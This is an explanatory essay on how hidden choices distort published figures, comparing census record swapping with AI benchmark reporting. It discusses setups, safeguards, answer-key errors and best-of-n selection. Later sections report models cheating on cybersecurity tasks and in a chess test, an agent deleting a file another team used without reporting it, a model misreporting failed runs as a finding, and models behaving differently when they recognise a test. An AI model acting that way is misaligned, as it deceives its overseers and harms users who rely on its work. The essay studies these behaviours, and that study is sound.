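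Bailie and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much privacy swapping provides. They analyzed an algorithm of their own that gives every household the same chance of selection and then shuffles the locations of the selected households that share the same matching keys. They proved that it satisfies a version of differential privacy, provided one sets aside everything that swapping leaves unchanged. For swap rates p of up to one half, the privacy parameter is

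ε = ln(b + 1) − ln(p / (1 − p)),

where b is the number of households in the largest group with the same keys. Using b = 3.65 million and rates of 2 to 4 percent, they put ε between 18.3 and 19 for the 2010 census, as an upper bound. Since e^19 is about 178 million, the guarantee by itself excludes very little. They stress that the figure describes their algorithm with settings chosen to resemble the Bureau's, because the actual procedure differed in several ways. It targeted unusual households, for instance, and exchanged them in pairs.

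They also tested the algorithm on real data. The individual records of the 1940 census are public and predate swapping, so the team could compare counts before and after a swap. They swapped households between Massachusetts counties, matching them on size, and counted the owner-occupied homes in each county. At a swap rate of 50 percent, the count rose from 49,656 to 67,357 in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and fell from 593 to 471 on Nantucket. The total number of homes in each county stayed the same.

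Christ and colleagues' formula predicts the Suffolk result well, although they devised it for a different model. Owners held 22.0 percent of Suffolk's homes and 38.1 percent of the state's, so a swap rate of 50 percent should raise the county's share to about 30.0 percent, and in the test it rose to 29.8 percent. At a more realistic rate of 2 percent, the formula predicts a shift of 0.3 points, or about 730 homes.

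The Massachusetts test still does not show what happened in 2010. If tenure was one of the Bureau's matching keys, as Bailie and colleagues state in their own appendix, the real procedure did not change the number of owned homes in any county.

| | Ballesteros and colleagues | Christ and colleagues (formula) | Bailie and colleagues (1940 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the original data | Synthetic 2010 households in five states | None needed | Real households in Massachusetts |
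| What changes places | Households | Single records | Households |
| Who is selected | Mostly unusual households | Anyone, with equal probability | Any household, with equal probability |
| Where partners come from | Nearby tracts | The whole dataset | The whole state |
| Matching keys | Number of people and of adults | None | Number of people |
| Swap rate | Mainly 2% and 10% | Any | 1% to 50% |

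None of the three teams had the Bureau's original 2010 records. (Nicolas Kim had earlier tested swapping on true survey records from one Pennsylvania county, with special access through the Bureau.) The three teams still agree that swapping tends to pull an area's makeup toward that of its surroundings, and that the error is largest where the two differ most. I trust that conclusion more than any of the individual numbers, because it follows from exchanging households without matching them on the characteristic in question, whatever the other details of the method. The three approaches cannot determine the size of the error in a particular published figure, since that depends on the swap rate and on which households the Bureau actually moved.

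The missing information also affects research unrelated to privacy. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) cites studies in which a swap rate as low as 5 percent substantially reduced how often confidence intervals for the relationship between a swapped variable, such as location, and an unswapped one contained the true value. A researcher who knows the swapping procedure can widen the intervals to compensate. The public documentation for 2010, which the paper calls "deliberately deficient," gives users of those data no sound basis for doing so.

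### An error that outsiders did catch

Outsiders once detected a serious disclosure avoidance error in the Bureau's data without knowing the method or seeing the original records. The error was in the public use microdata samples, which are anonymous individual records released for research. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) compared the number of people of each age and sex in these samples with the Bureau's published tables.

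For the 2000 census, the two sources agreed to within 1.5 percent at every age up to 64 but diverged at 65. The largest sample implied that there were 895,052 women aged 65, about one-sixth fewer than the 1,079,328 in the table. Chance could not explain the gap, because the sample contained 5 percent of the population, or about 45,000 women of that age, and an estimate from a simple random sample of that size would typically be off by about half a percent. The tables were a reliable benchmark here because swapping households within a state cannot change a national count.

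The same problem appeared in the 2003 to 2006 samples from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey. The 2003 and 2004 samples showed more men than women at ages 65 and 66, when there should have been about 87 men for every 100 women. The monthly Current Population Survey had no published totals to compare against, so Alexander and colleagues looked at the ratio of men to women instead. It was implausibly high at the same ages from 2004 to 2009, which suggests those files had the same fault.

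The missing women were probably still in the files, but the Bureau's program seemed to have given people the wrong age or sex, because there were too many women in their early seventies and eighties and too many men aged 65. These errors distorted other statistics. In the 2006 survey sample, women listed as 65 had an unusually low marriage rate and women listed as 68 an unusually high one, but the 2007 sample did not show this pattern. Alexander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat everyone aged 65 or over as a single group or leave them out. Government agencies also used such samples, including to project Social Security's finances.

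Alexander and colleagues report that users had worked with the faulty data for "nearly a decade" before the Bureau warned them. The Bureau learned of the problem in 2008 and added a note to the documentation of the 2000 sample that October and to that of the annual survey in April 2009. Both notes mentioned only abnormal ratios of men to women, which understated the damage. The Bureau issued a corrected 2006 survey file in December 2009 but declined to replace the 2000 sample, because a new version made with a modified technique would pose a disclosure risk. The Bureau also would not explain what had gone wrong. Swapping, estimated values and added noise were all possible causes, so the case is evidence about secret protection methods in general rather than about household swapping.

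After two newspapers reported the findings, one of the Census Bureau's employment data programs issued a statement attributing the errors to disclosure avoidance (Census Bureau, 2010). According to the statement, the problem affected only the public samples, and the confidential files were sound.

Alexander and colleagues could find the error because the Bureau had published two products from the same census and only one contained it. Readers could not find swaps by comparing the 2010 publications. The Bureau computed them all from the same swapped file, so they agreed with one another even where they were wrong. To notice a swap, a reader needed information from outside the census, such as from knowing the couple on Liberty Island.

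## What AI developers withhold when they report a result

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. On the same day ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, also published a score of 62.7 percent for the same model. Both scores are correct, because ARC Prize had run the model with two different test setups, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained. The sentence giving the higher score in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, did not mention the setup.

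Someone who read only that sentence had as little reason to suspect that the setup affected the result as a census user had to suspect that records had been swapped. But with ARC Prize's second figure, anyone could calculate the effect, which was 37 percentage points.

### One score taken apart

A score depends on the model's version and safeguards, the questions, the answer key, the test setup, the number of attempts and the grader. To check it, an outsider would also want the transcripts (the full records of what the model did) and would want to know which other results the developer could have reported. ARC Prize's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides much of this information for the 99.9 percent score.

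| Part of the result | Published | Withheld or not stated in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's name | Whether users got the same snapshot |
| Safeguards | – | Whether any were active |
| Test questions | 25 sample games | The games behind the score |
| Answer key and grader | The game itself decides when a player completes a level, and a rule compares the number of moves with a human baseline | – |
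| Test setup | Both setups and the testing code | The private reasoning that one setup carries from move to move |
| Attempts | Six levels of reasoning effort in each setup | How often the model played each game |
| Transcripts | Extracts from the model's notes | The private reasoning |
| Choice of result | All twelve scores | – |

ARC Prize scores a model by comparing its number of moves on each level with the median among people who completed that level, not by the share of games it won. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

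In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. Not even ARC Prize can read that reasoning. The effect of the setup depends on how much effort the tester tells the model to spend on reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
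|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's headline figure is the highest of the twelve scores. Choosing the highest makes little difference in the adapted setup, where all six scores are within about three points of one another. In the standard setup they differ by as much as 45 points, so a reader who knew the setup would still need to know the effort level.

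OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official setup and 38.3 percent with two settings changed. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With its two changes, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history.

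ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argues that customers use the model with those settings on. Each side has a point, because ARC Prize is measuring how models compare under identical conditions, while OpenAI is measuring how well one model works with the settings its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

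Without the labels, readers can easily credit a model with gains that came from the setup. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent suggests a gain of 92 points, but on what appears to be the same standard setup, the gain was 55 points. Developers' comparison tables carry a similar risk. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figures for competitors' models mostly come from the competitors' publications or public leaderboards, whose setups may differ from Anthropic's.

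TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The advance seems small or large depending on which of GPT-6 Astra's scores it is compared with. GPT-6 Astra had scored 0.1 points lower in the adapted setup and 37 points lower in the standard one.

### Which model took the test

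One model name can cover several systems. Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training, and they often keep a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. In its September card, Anthropic is fairly clear about which system it tested. The results come from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise, and each section names the configuration that Anthropic tested. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can use, blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity.

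Even so, the card's summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in those fields, while the methods section states that it "has no safeguards." To judge how much the model could help someone make a weapon, a reader would need to know which description applied during the test.

Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic had published both scores in one table, with a footnote on the difference.

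Outside testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 had a harder time. When its safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's coding tool, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the answer did not mention the switch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had done which task. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. Two honest testers could therefore publish different scores for "Fable 5," and a reader without the logs could not explain the difference.

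OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra includes a safety result with similar gaps. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task oversteps the limits of its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards," and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. OpenAI's sentence reporting these rates is unclear about whether GPT-6 Astra also ran without safeguards, so the improvement could be entirely in the model or partly due to the safeguards.

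That passage also omits the number of cases, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence behind "0 percent" is. A model that oversteps 10 percent of the time would show no violations in 20 independent cases about one time in eight (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). With 500 cases, the same result would be overwhelming evidence against a rate that high.

### Errors in the answer key

Testers often keep questions and answers private to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model scores well because its training data included the test material. This secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing errors in the official answers.

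For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research-level physics problems with unpublished answers and asked the contributors not to publish their solutions soon. The team first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, then consulted the experts who had supplied them and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with the model, which finished with 49 out of 50. If left uncorrected, each error would have lowered its score by two percentage points, and an outsider who saw only the score would have blamed the model.

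The team describes rechecking answers that disagreed with the key. If a model had agreed with a wrong key, nobody would have had a reason to check. Such a match is unlikely when the answers are long decimals that nobody could guess, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an expert and a model could have made the same mistake.

The team also found that two of its questions did not fully specify their conventions, and adjusted the marking to accept the alternatives it had seen. It has since published the problems and the full test configuration, so other physicists can look for errors it missed.

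Errors are common in public tests as well. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six physics benchmarks, mostly on questions where GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The physicists sorted the apparent failures by cause:

| Benchmark | Questions examined | Faulty question or answer key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
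| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. At least 43 percent of the physics questions were faulty, and the true share may be higher because the physicists did not examine those the model had apparently answered correctly. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse, which judged about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

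Some of the grading mistakes were elementary. One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope around three balls. The model's answer was P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 shows, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. Much of that rise comes from how the audit worked. The physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed and removed the faulty ones. If the model scored zero on all 86 removed questions and its other results stayed the same, removing them alone would raise the score to about 82 percent. Ambiguous questions stayed in if the model had guessed the intended meaning. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, is more convincing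 because the physicists examined all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one.

The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 32.3 percent on CritPt's 70 challenges, whose answer key is secret. Ansari and colleagues could not see the official solutions or the verdicts on individual challenges, so their experts worked out their own solutions to 56 of the challenges. The model scored 82.6 percent against these solutions, before anyone changed the wording of the questions.

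The smaller set of questions can explain only a small part of the gap. An average of 32.3 percent on 70 challenges equals full credit on 22.6 of them. Even if the model had earned all of that credit on the 56 challenges in the audit, it would have scored only 40 percent there. The remaining 42 points must come mainly from some mix of wrong official answers, faulty grading and differences in the setup, such as the model's access to software tools in the audit. Tools are probably not the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro used none and still rose from 17.7 percent on the full set to 54.6 percent on the 54 challenges that the experts kept after repairs.

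With the official solutions, an outsider could check the 56 challenges one by one to find how much each cause contributed. Without them, the new score depends on the auditors' solutions just as the old one depended on the official key. The auditors' view has some support, because Anthropic independently reported expert corrections to CritPt and its September card includes a test called "CritPT-Corrected."

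A tester can check a private test without publishing it. For ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games, the organizers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had independently solved, according to their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This is good evidence that people can solve each puzzle. Such a check would be much harder to arrange for research physics, where few people can attempt a given problem.

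### Attempts and the choice of runs

An AI model's answers usually involve some randomness, so it can get different scores on the same test. A developer that runs a test several times and publishes only the best score will overstate what the model can do, even if that score is genuine.

Take the invented developer whose model completed 124 of 200 hacking exercises, or 62 percent. Suppose that the model really has a 58 percent chance of completing each one. If p is that chance and N is the number of exercises, the standard deviation of the score from one run is

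√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The best of n runs is on average about c_n standard deviations above the true rate, where c_n is a constant that grows slowly with n:

| Runs | c_n | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64.5% |

The published 62 percent is thus about the score to expect from the best of five runs by a model that averages 58 percent. An auditor who recomputed the score from that run's transcripts would count 124 successes and confirm it. An independent retest would probably give a lower score, but a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. To show that the published run was the best of five, the developer would have to disclose the other four.

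The example somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the exercises in a real test vary in difficulty. A model that always solves the easy ones and never the hardest has less variable scores. But a developer that also tries different prompts, tools and effort levels has more results to choose from, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how widely those results can vary.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the temptation is to report the worst run, because a low score makes a model look safer. The worst of the same five runs would average about 54 percent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that stable outside access to a model makes it harder for developers to pick their best runs. They also warn that testers who can reach only the commercial product may underestimate a model, because its safeguards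 can hide what it can do.

Using several attempts is legitimate if the developer explains how it counts them. Ansari and colleagues report both the average score over four attempts and the share of questions that a model solved at least once in four. On the corrected HLE-Physics, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model, averaged 51.1 percent but solved 78.4 percent of the questions at least once. The average is a better guide for someone who will ask once and rely on the answer, while the higher figure suits someone who can easily check each attempt and discard the failures.

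Reporting a single run avoids the problem of selection, but chance can distort the result. Chandra and colleagues disclosed that they ran their full test only once per agent and condition. An agent based on the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. The team traces most of this odd result to one early sign error that spread through a group of linked problems.

Developers also choose which tests to report. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. There may be an innocent reason for the omission. A journalist could notice it because GDPval is well known, but could not have noticed if OpenAI had left out a poor result on a test it had never mentioned.

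### Gaps that readers can and cannot see

A redaction, like a suppressed cell in a census table, shows readers that something is missing. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers of its models, and included a section on the scope of the redactions. The report refers to one model only as "Model 2," probably because Anthropic had not released it. Readers cannot learn what Model 2 is, but they know it exists and can ask about it, and a reviewer with the full text could judge whether the omission was reasonable.

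An unstated choice resembles Census record swapping because the published result still looks complete. Readers would have seen the same 99.9 percent even if the standard setup had given 95 percent or 20 percent.

Some omissions are visible only to a careful reader. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined a figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's method detected that recognizing a test had shaped the model's behavior in 43 percent of the transcripts from one safety audit, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount the audit's other results. This is one reader's criticism, but Anthropic had published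 enough for others to judge whether it is fair.

Developers have better reasons for withholding some parts than others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and must keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. Because the confidentiality terms cover unreleased snapshots, transcripts from an early version could stay secret even after the finished model comes out. OpenAI says it aims to protect confidential information and intellectual property and to check the facts. Charnock and colleagues add that someone with deeper access could work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words, or learn how to get around its safeguards.

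These are serious reasons to withhold transcripts and a model's inner workings. They hardly apply to the number of runs, the effort level, or whether the safeguards were on. A developer could usually state those details in a sentence without helping a competitor or an attacker.

Stating them also can expose mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable had done best on one test from "max" to "high." In its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to clarify that one capability index was an internal version, not the public leaderboard. Most readers would not have noticed anything wrong with the figures before these corrections.

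It is hard to know how common such gaps are. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, but this is a general judgment, not a count. A researcher could count how many system cards state the number of attempts behind each score, but could not learn from the cards how many runs the developers left out.

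## Where the census comparison holds and where it fails

A reader of AI scores needs to know how many runs a developer left out, for much the same reason a demographer needed the swap rate. If the invented developer's 62 percent on its hacking exercises was the best of five runs, the model's true rate is probably nearer 58 percent. If it was the best of twenty, the true rate is probably nearer 55 percent. Only the developer knows how many runs there were, so nobody else can tell how far to correct the score.

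### Tests that outsiders never see

The census comparison is strongest when a developer writes its own test and runs it in private, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-6 Astra overstepped the limits of its assignment 0 percent of the time. Outsiders have neither the test cases nor the transcripts, so they can't recompute that figure, just as a demographer couldn't recompute a swapped table. The comparison is weaker for a public benchmark, whose questions anyone can read, and weakest when the model is also on sale.

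Census tables and AI evaluation scores also both look more exact than they are. Ballesteros and colleagues write that census users stopped treating the tables as exact only when the Bureau announced differential privacy and released files showing its effects. AI developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, to a tenth of a percentage point. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests of AI models, gives its scores on the same questions a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Readers of AI scores are probably more suspicious than census users were, because they often see two different scores for one model, while nobody published a rival census of 2010.

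### An altered record and a measurement

The Bureau could calculate exactly how much swapping changed a town's figures by subtracting the original figures from the swapped ones. The original data also contain counting errors, but the difference measures only the error that swapping added.

Some choices in AI testing produce an error of this kind. A developer that publishes the best of five identical runs overstates an average that it could easily calculate. The choice of test setup is different. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart, but neither was wrong, and OpenAI has no unaltered score to check them against. If it published everything, readers would know the conditions behind each score but would still have to decide which were closest to their own use of the model.

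### Who gains from the secrecy

The Census Bureau kept its records closed to protect the people in them. Officials had a reputation to defend when critics attacked swapping, but they gained nothing from whether a swap raised or lowered a county's reported Asian population. An AI developer that withholds a biological weapons test may also be protecting other people, but it is protecting its trade secrets too, and it sells the product being scored. Readers of AI scores therefore cannot assume, as census users reasonably could, that the hidden errors do not favor the organization publishing the results.

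The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can present a model flatteringly without publishing false numbers. OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tied at 61 points on the testing company's broad Intelligence Index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The new model did gain two points on the company's coding index, while using a third as much text. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* noted that OpenAI's charts still showed Astra ahead almost everywhere else. All these figures can be right, since they come from different tests, but OpenAI chose which ones to include in its announcement.

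Because a developer is free to disclose, readers can also infer something from its silence. The Bureau would have kept its swap rate secret whether the rate was high or low, so users could infer nothing about the rate from the secrecy. A developer that ran a test only once has good reason to say so, because this is easy to do and makes the score more credible. When a developer does not report the number of runs, readers therefore have some reason to suspect that there were several. This is weak evidence, since developers also omit such details out of habit, but it would be stronger if most other developers published them.

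### Questions that spoil when published

The 2020 figures did not become less accurate when the Bureau published its TopDown algorithm. Publishing the settings for swapping would have made respondents easier to identify, but it would not have changed any number in the tables. Test questions differ because they measure models less accurately once the models can find the answers.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, which included searching the internet for published solutions. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent,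 but eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

According to Kouremetis, an earlier review by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in just 0.3 percent of the logs from another cybersecurity test, Cybench. That figure is a share of all logs, so it is not directly comparable with the other study's figure, which is a share of passes. NIST also cautions that it counts only the cases its transcript-reading tool detects. In either study, someone with only the pass rates could not have told how many passes were genuine.

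Keeping questions secret can therefore make a score more accurate but harder to check. Independent testers face the same choice, and when they keep their questions private, readers have to trust them instead of the developer. Epoch AI also reviews other organizations' benchmarks. In October, it judged one benchmark verified and three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four more for lack of information (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

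### Models that recognize a test

Census records stay the same however often someone tabulates them. An AI model may notice that it is taking a test and behave differently, in which case its score describes its behavior under observation. The effect on a measured rate of misconduct m is

m = r × m_T + (1 − r) × m_U,

where r is the share of test runs in which recognition changes what the model does, m_T is the rate of misconduct in those runs, and m_U is the rate in the others. Someone who plans to use the model mostly wants to know m_U.

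Suppose a developer measures misconduct in 2 percent of runs, and the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a test in 43 percent of runs, the share Anthropic's method detected in one safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the misconduct rate in the other runs is 0.02/0.57, or about 3.5 percent. If the method missed many cases and the true share is 80 percent, the rate is 10 percent. If the model instead behaved worse when it recognized a test, perhaps because it treated the test as a game, the rate in the other runs would be below 2 percent. This is why cheema wanted Anthropic to state the direction of the change.

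So r creates the same problem as the swap rate, except that the developer may not know r either. Opening the developer's files would help only in part. An outside rerun may not help at all, because the model can recognize the outsider's test too, and the two scores would then agree for the wrong reason. A developer can compare test behavior with records of ordinary use, which outsiders rarely see.

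### Running the test again

The most important difference from the census is that outsiders can test a released model themselves. Epoch AI has compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the scores developers published for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The table omits one of them, Mistral Large, because its published score came from another tester, and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI discusses separately.

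| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 65% | 55% | 3 |

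In the first seven rows, the reruns broadly confirm the developers' figures. Six of the seven published figures are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across all seven is only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Its statistical test would have flagged a single model only if the gap was at least roughly four to six points, so a developer could have gained a point or two by choosing its best run without anyone noticing.

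The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI had run the test 16 times and attributed the gap to different settings. It could not say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Rerunning the test was enough to detect a difference, but Epoch AI needed the original settings to identify it.

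Larger tasks leave more room for disagreement. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent in Epoch AI's setup and 76.3 percent in OpenAI's, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Its successor, GPT-5.2, reached 74 percent in Epoch AI's setup, closer to OpenAI's figure. The post attributes the gap to the software that runs the model during the test. This is plausible because Epoch AI found that changing this software alone could move GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. But if honest differences in setup can change scores this much, a gap of eight points doesn't show whether a developer inflated its score.

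Outsiders make mistakes as well. Many of them reach a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty answers or cut them short. One service never received the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one test between two ways of connecting to its model. When a rerun gives a lower score, the developer can often reply, sometimes correctly, that the outsider did not run the model properly.

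With enough effort, an outsider can sometimes match a published figure despite missing documentation. Nexairi Mentis describes a researcher who reproduced OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had not documented how the model behaves without tools, and that behavior affects the scores.

### Real work and cheating

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which used 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would set for a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of those requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

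In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then mistakenly presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that the October leaders were also close on that index, with 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. The index and the work test therefore gave consistent results for the leading pair in October but not for their successors in November.

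Another outside test in November reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design, but found it poor at software engineering. Epoch AI's test covers the work of one research organization, and a model that is better at that work may be worse at law, so these disagreements do not show that anyone misreported a score. Neither test repeated a developer's published measurement, so neither can confirm or refute one.

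The second major outside result, from December, comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security startup Gray Swan. It includes a test of how often agents (models that act on their own with tools) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

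These results lend some support to OpenAI's figure of 0 percent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, since both tests cover agents that overstep limits. But the models differ, and outsiders can't tell how similar the test cases are because both organizations keep them private.

Other measurements of cheating use other definitions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts may miss cases. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test measured "your ability to play chess," and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of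 five games. Whether the first 20 games count as cheating depends on what "your ability" includes, so readers who cannot see the instructions can learn little from a cheating rate.

### Beyond the reach of a rerun

An outsider without special access can test only what a developer releases to the public. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard problems from Epoch AI, when no available model exceeded 2 percent. Epoch AI tested o3 after its release and got a lower score. According to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, the earlier figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Epoch AI's test corrected what customers might expect of the released model, but it could not confirm or refute OpenAI's figure for the more powerful version.

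Some models do important work before the public can use them. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Mathematicians can check the proof without the model, but they cannot measure how often the model fails or misbehaves.

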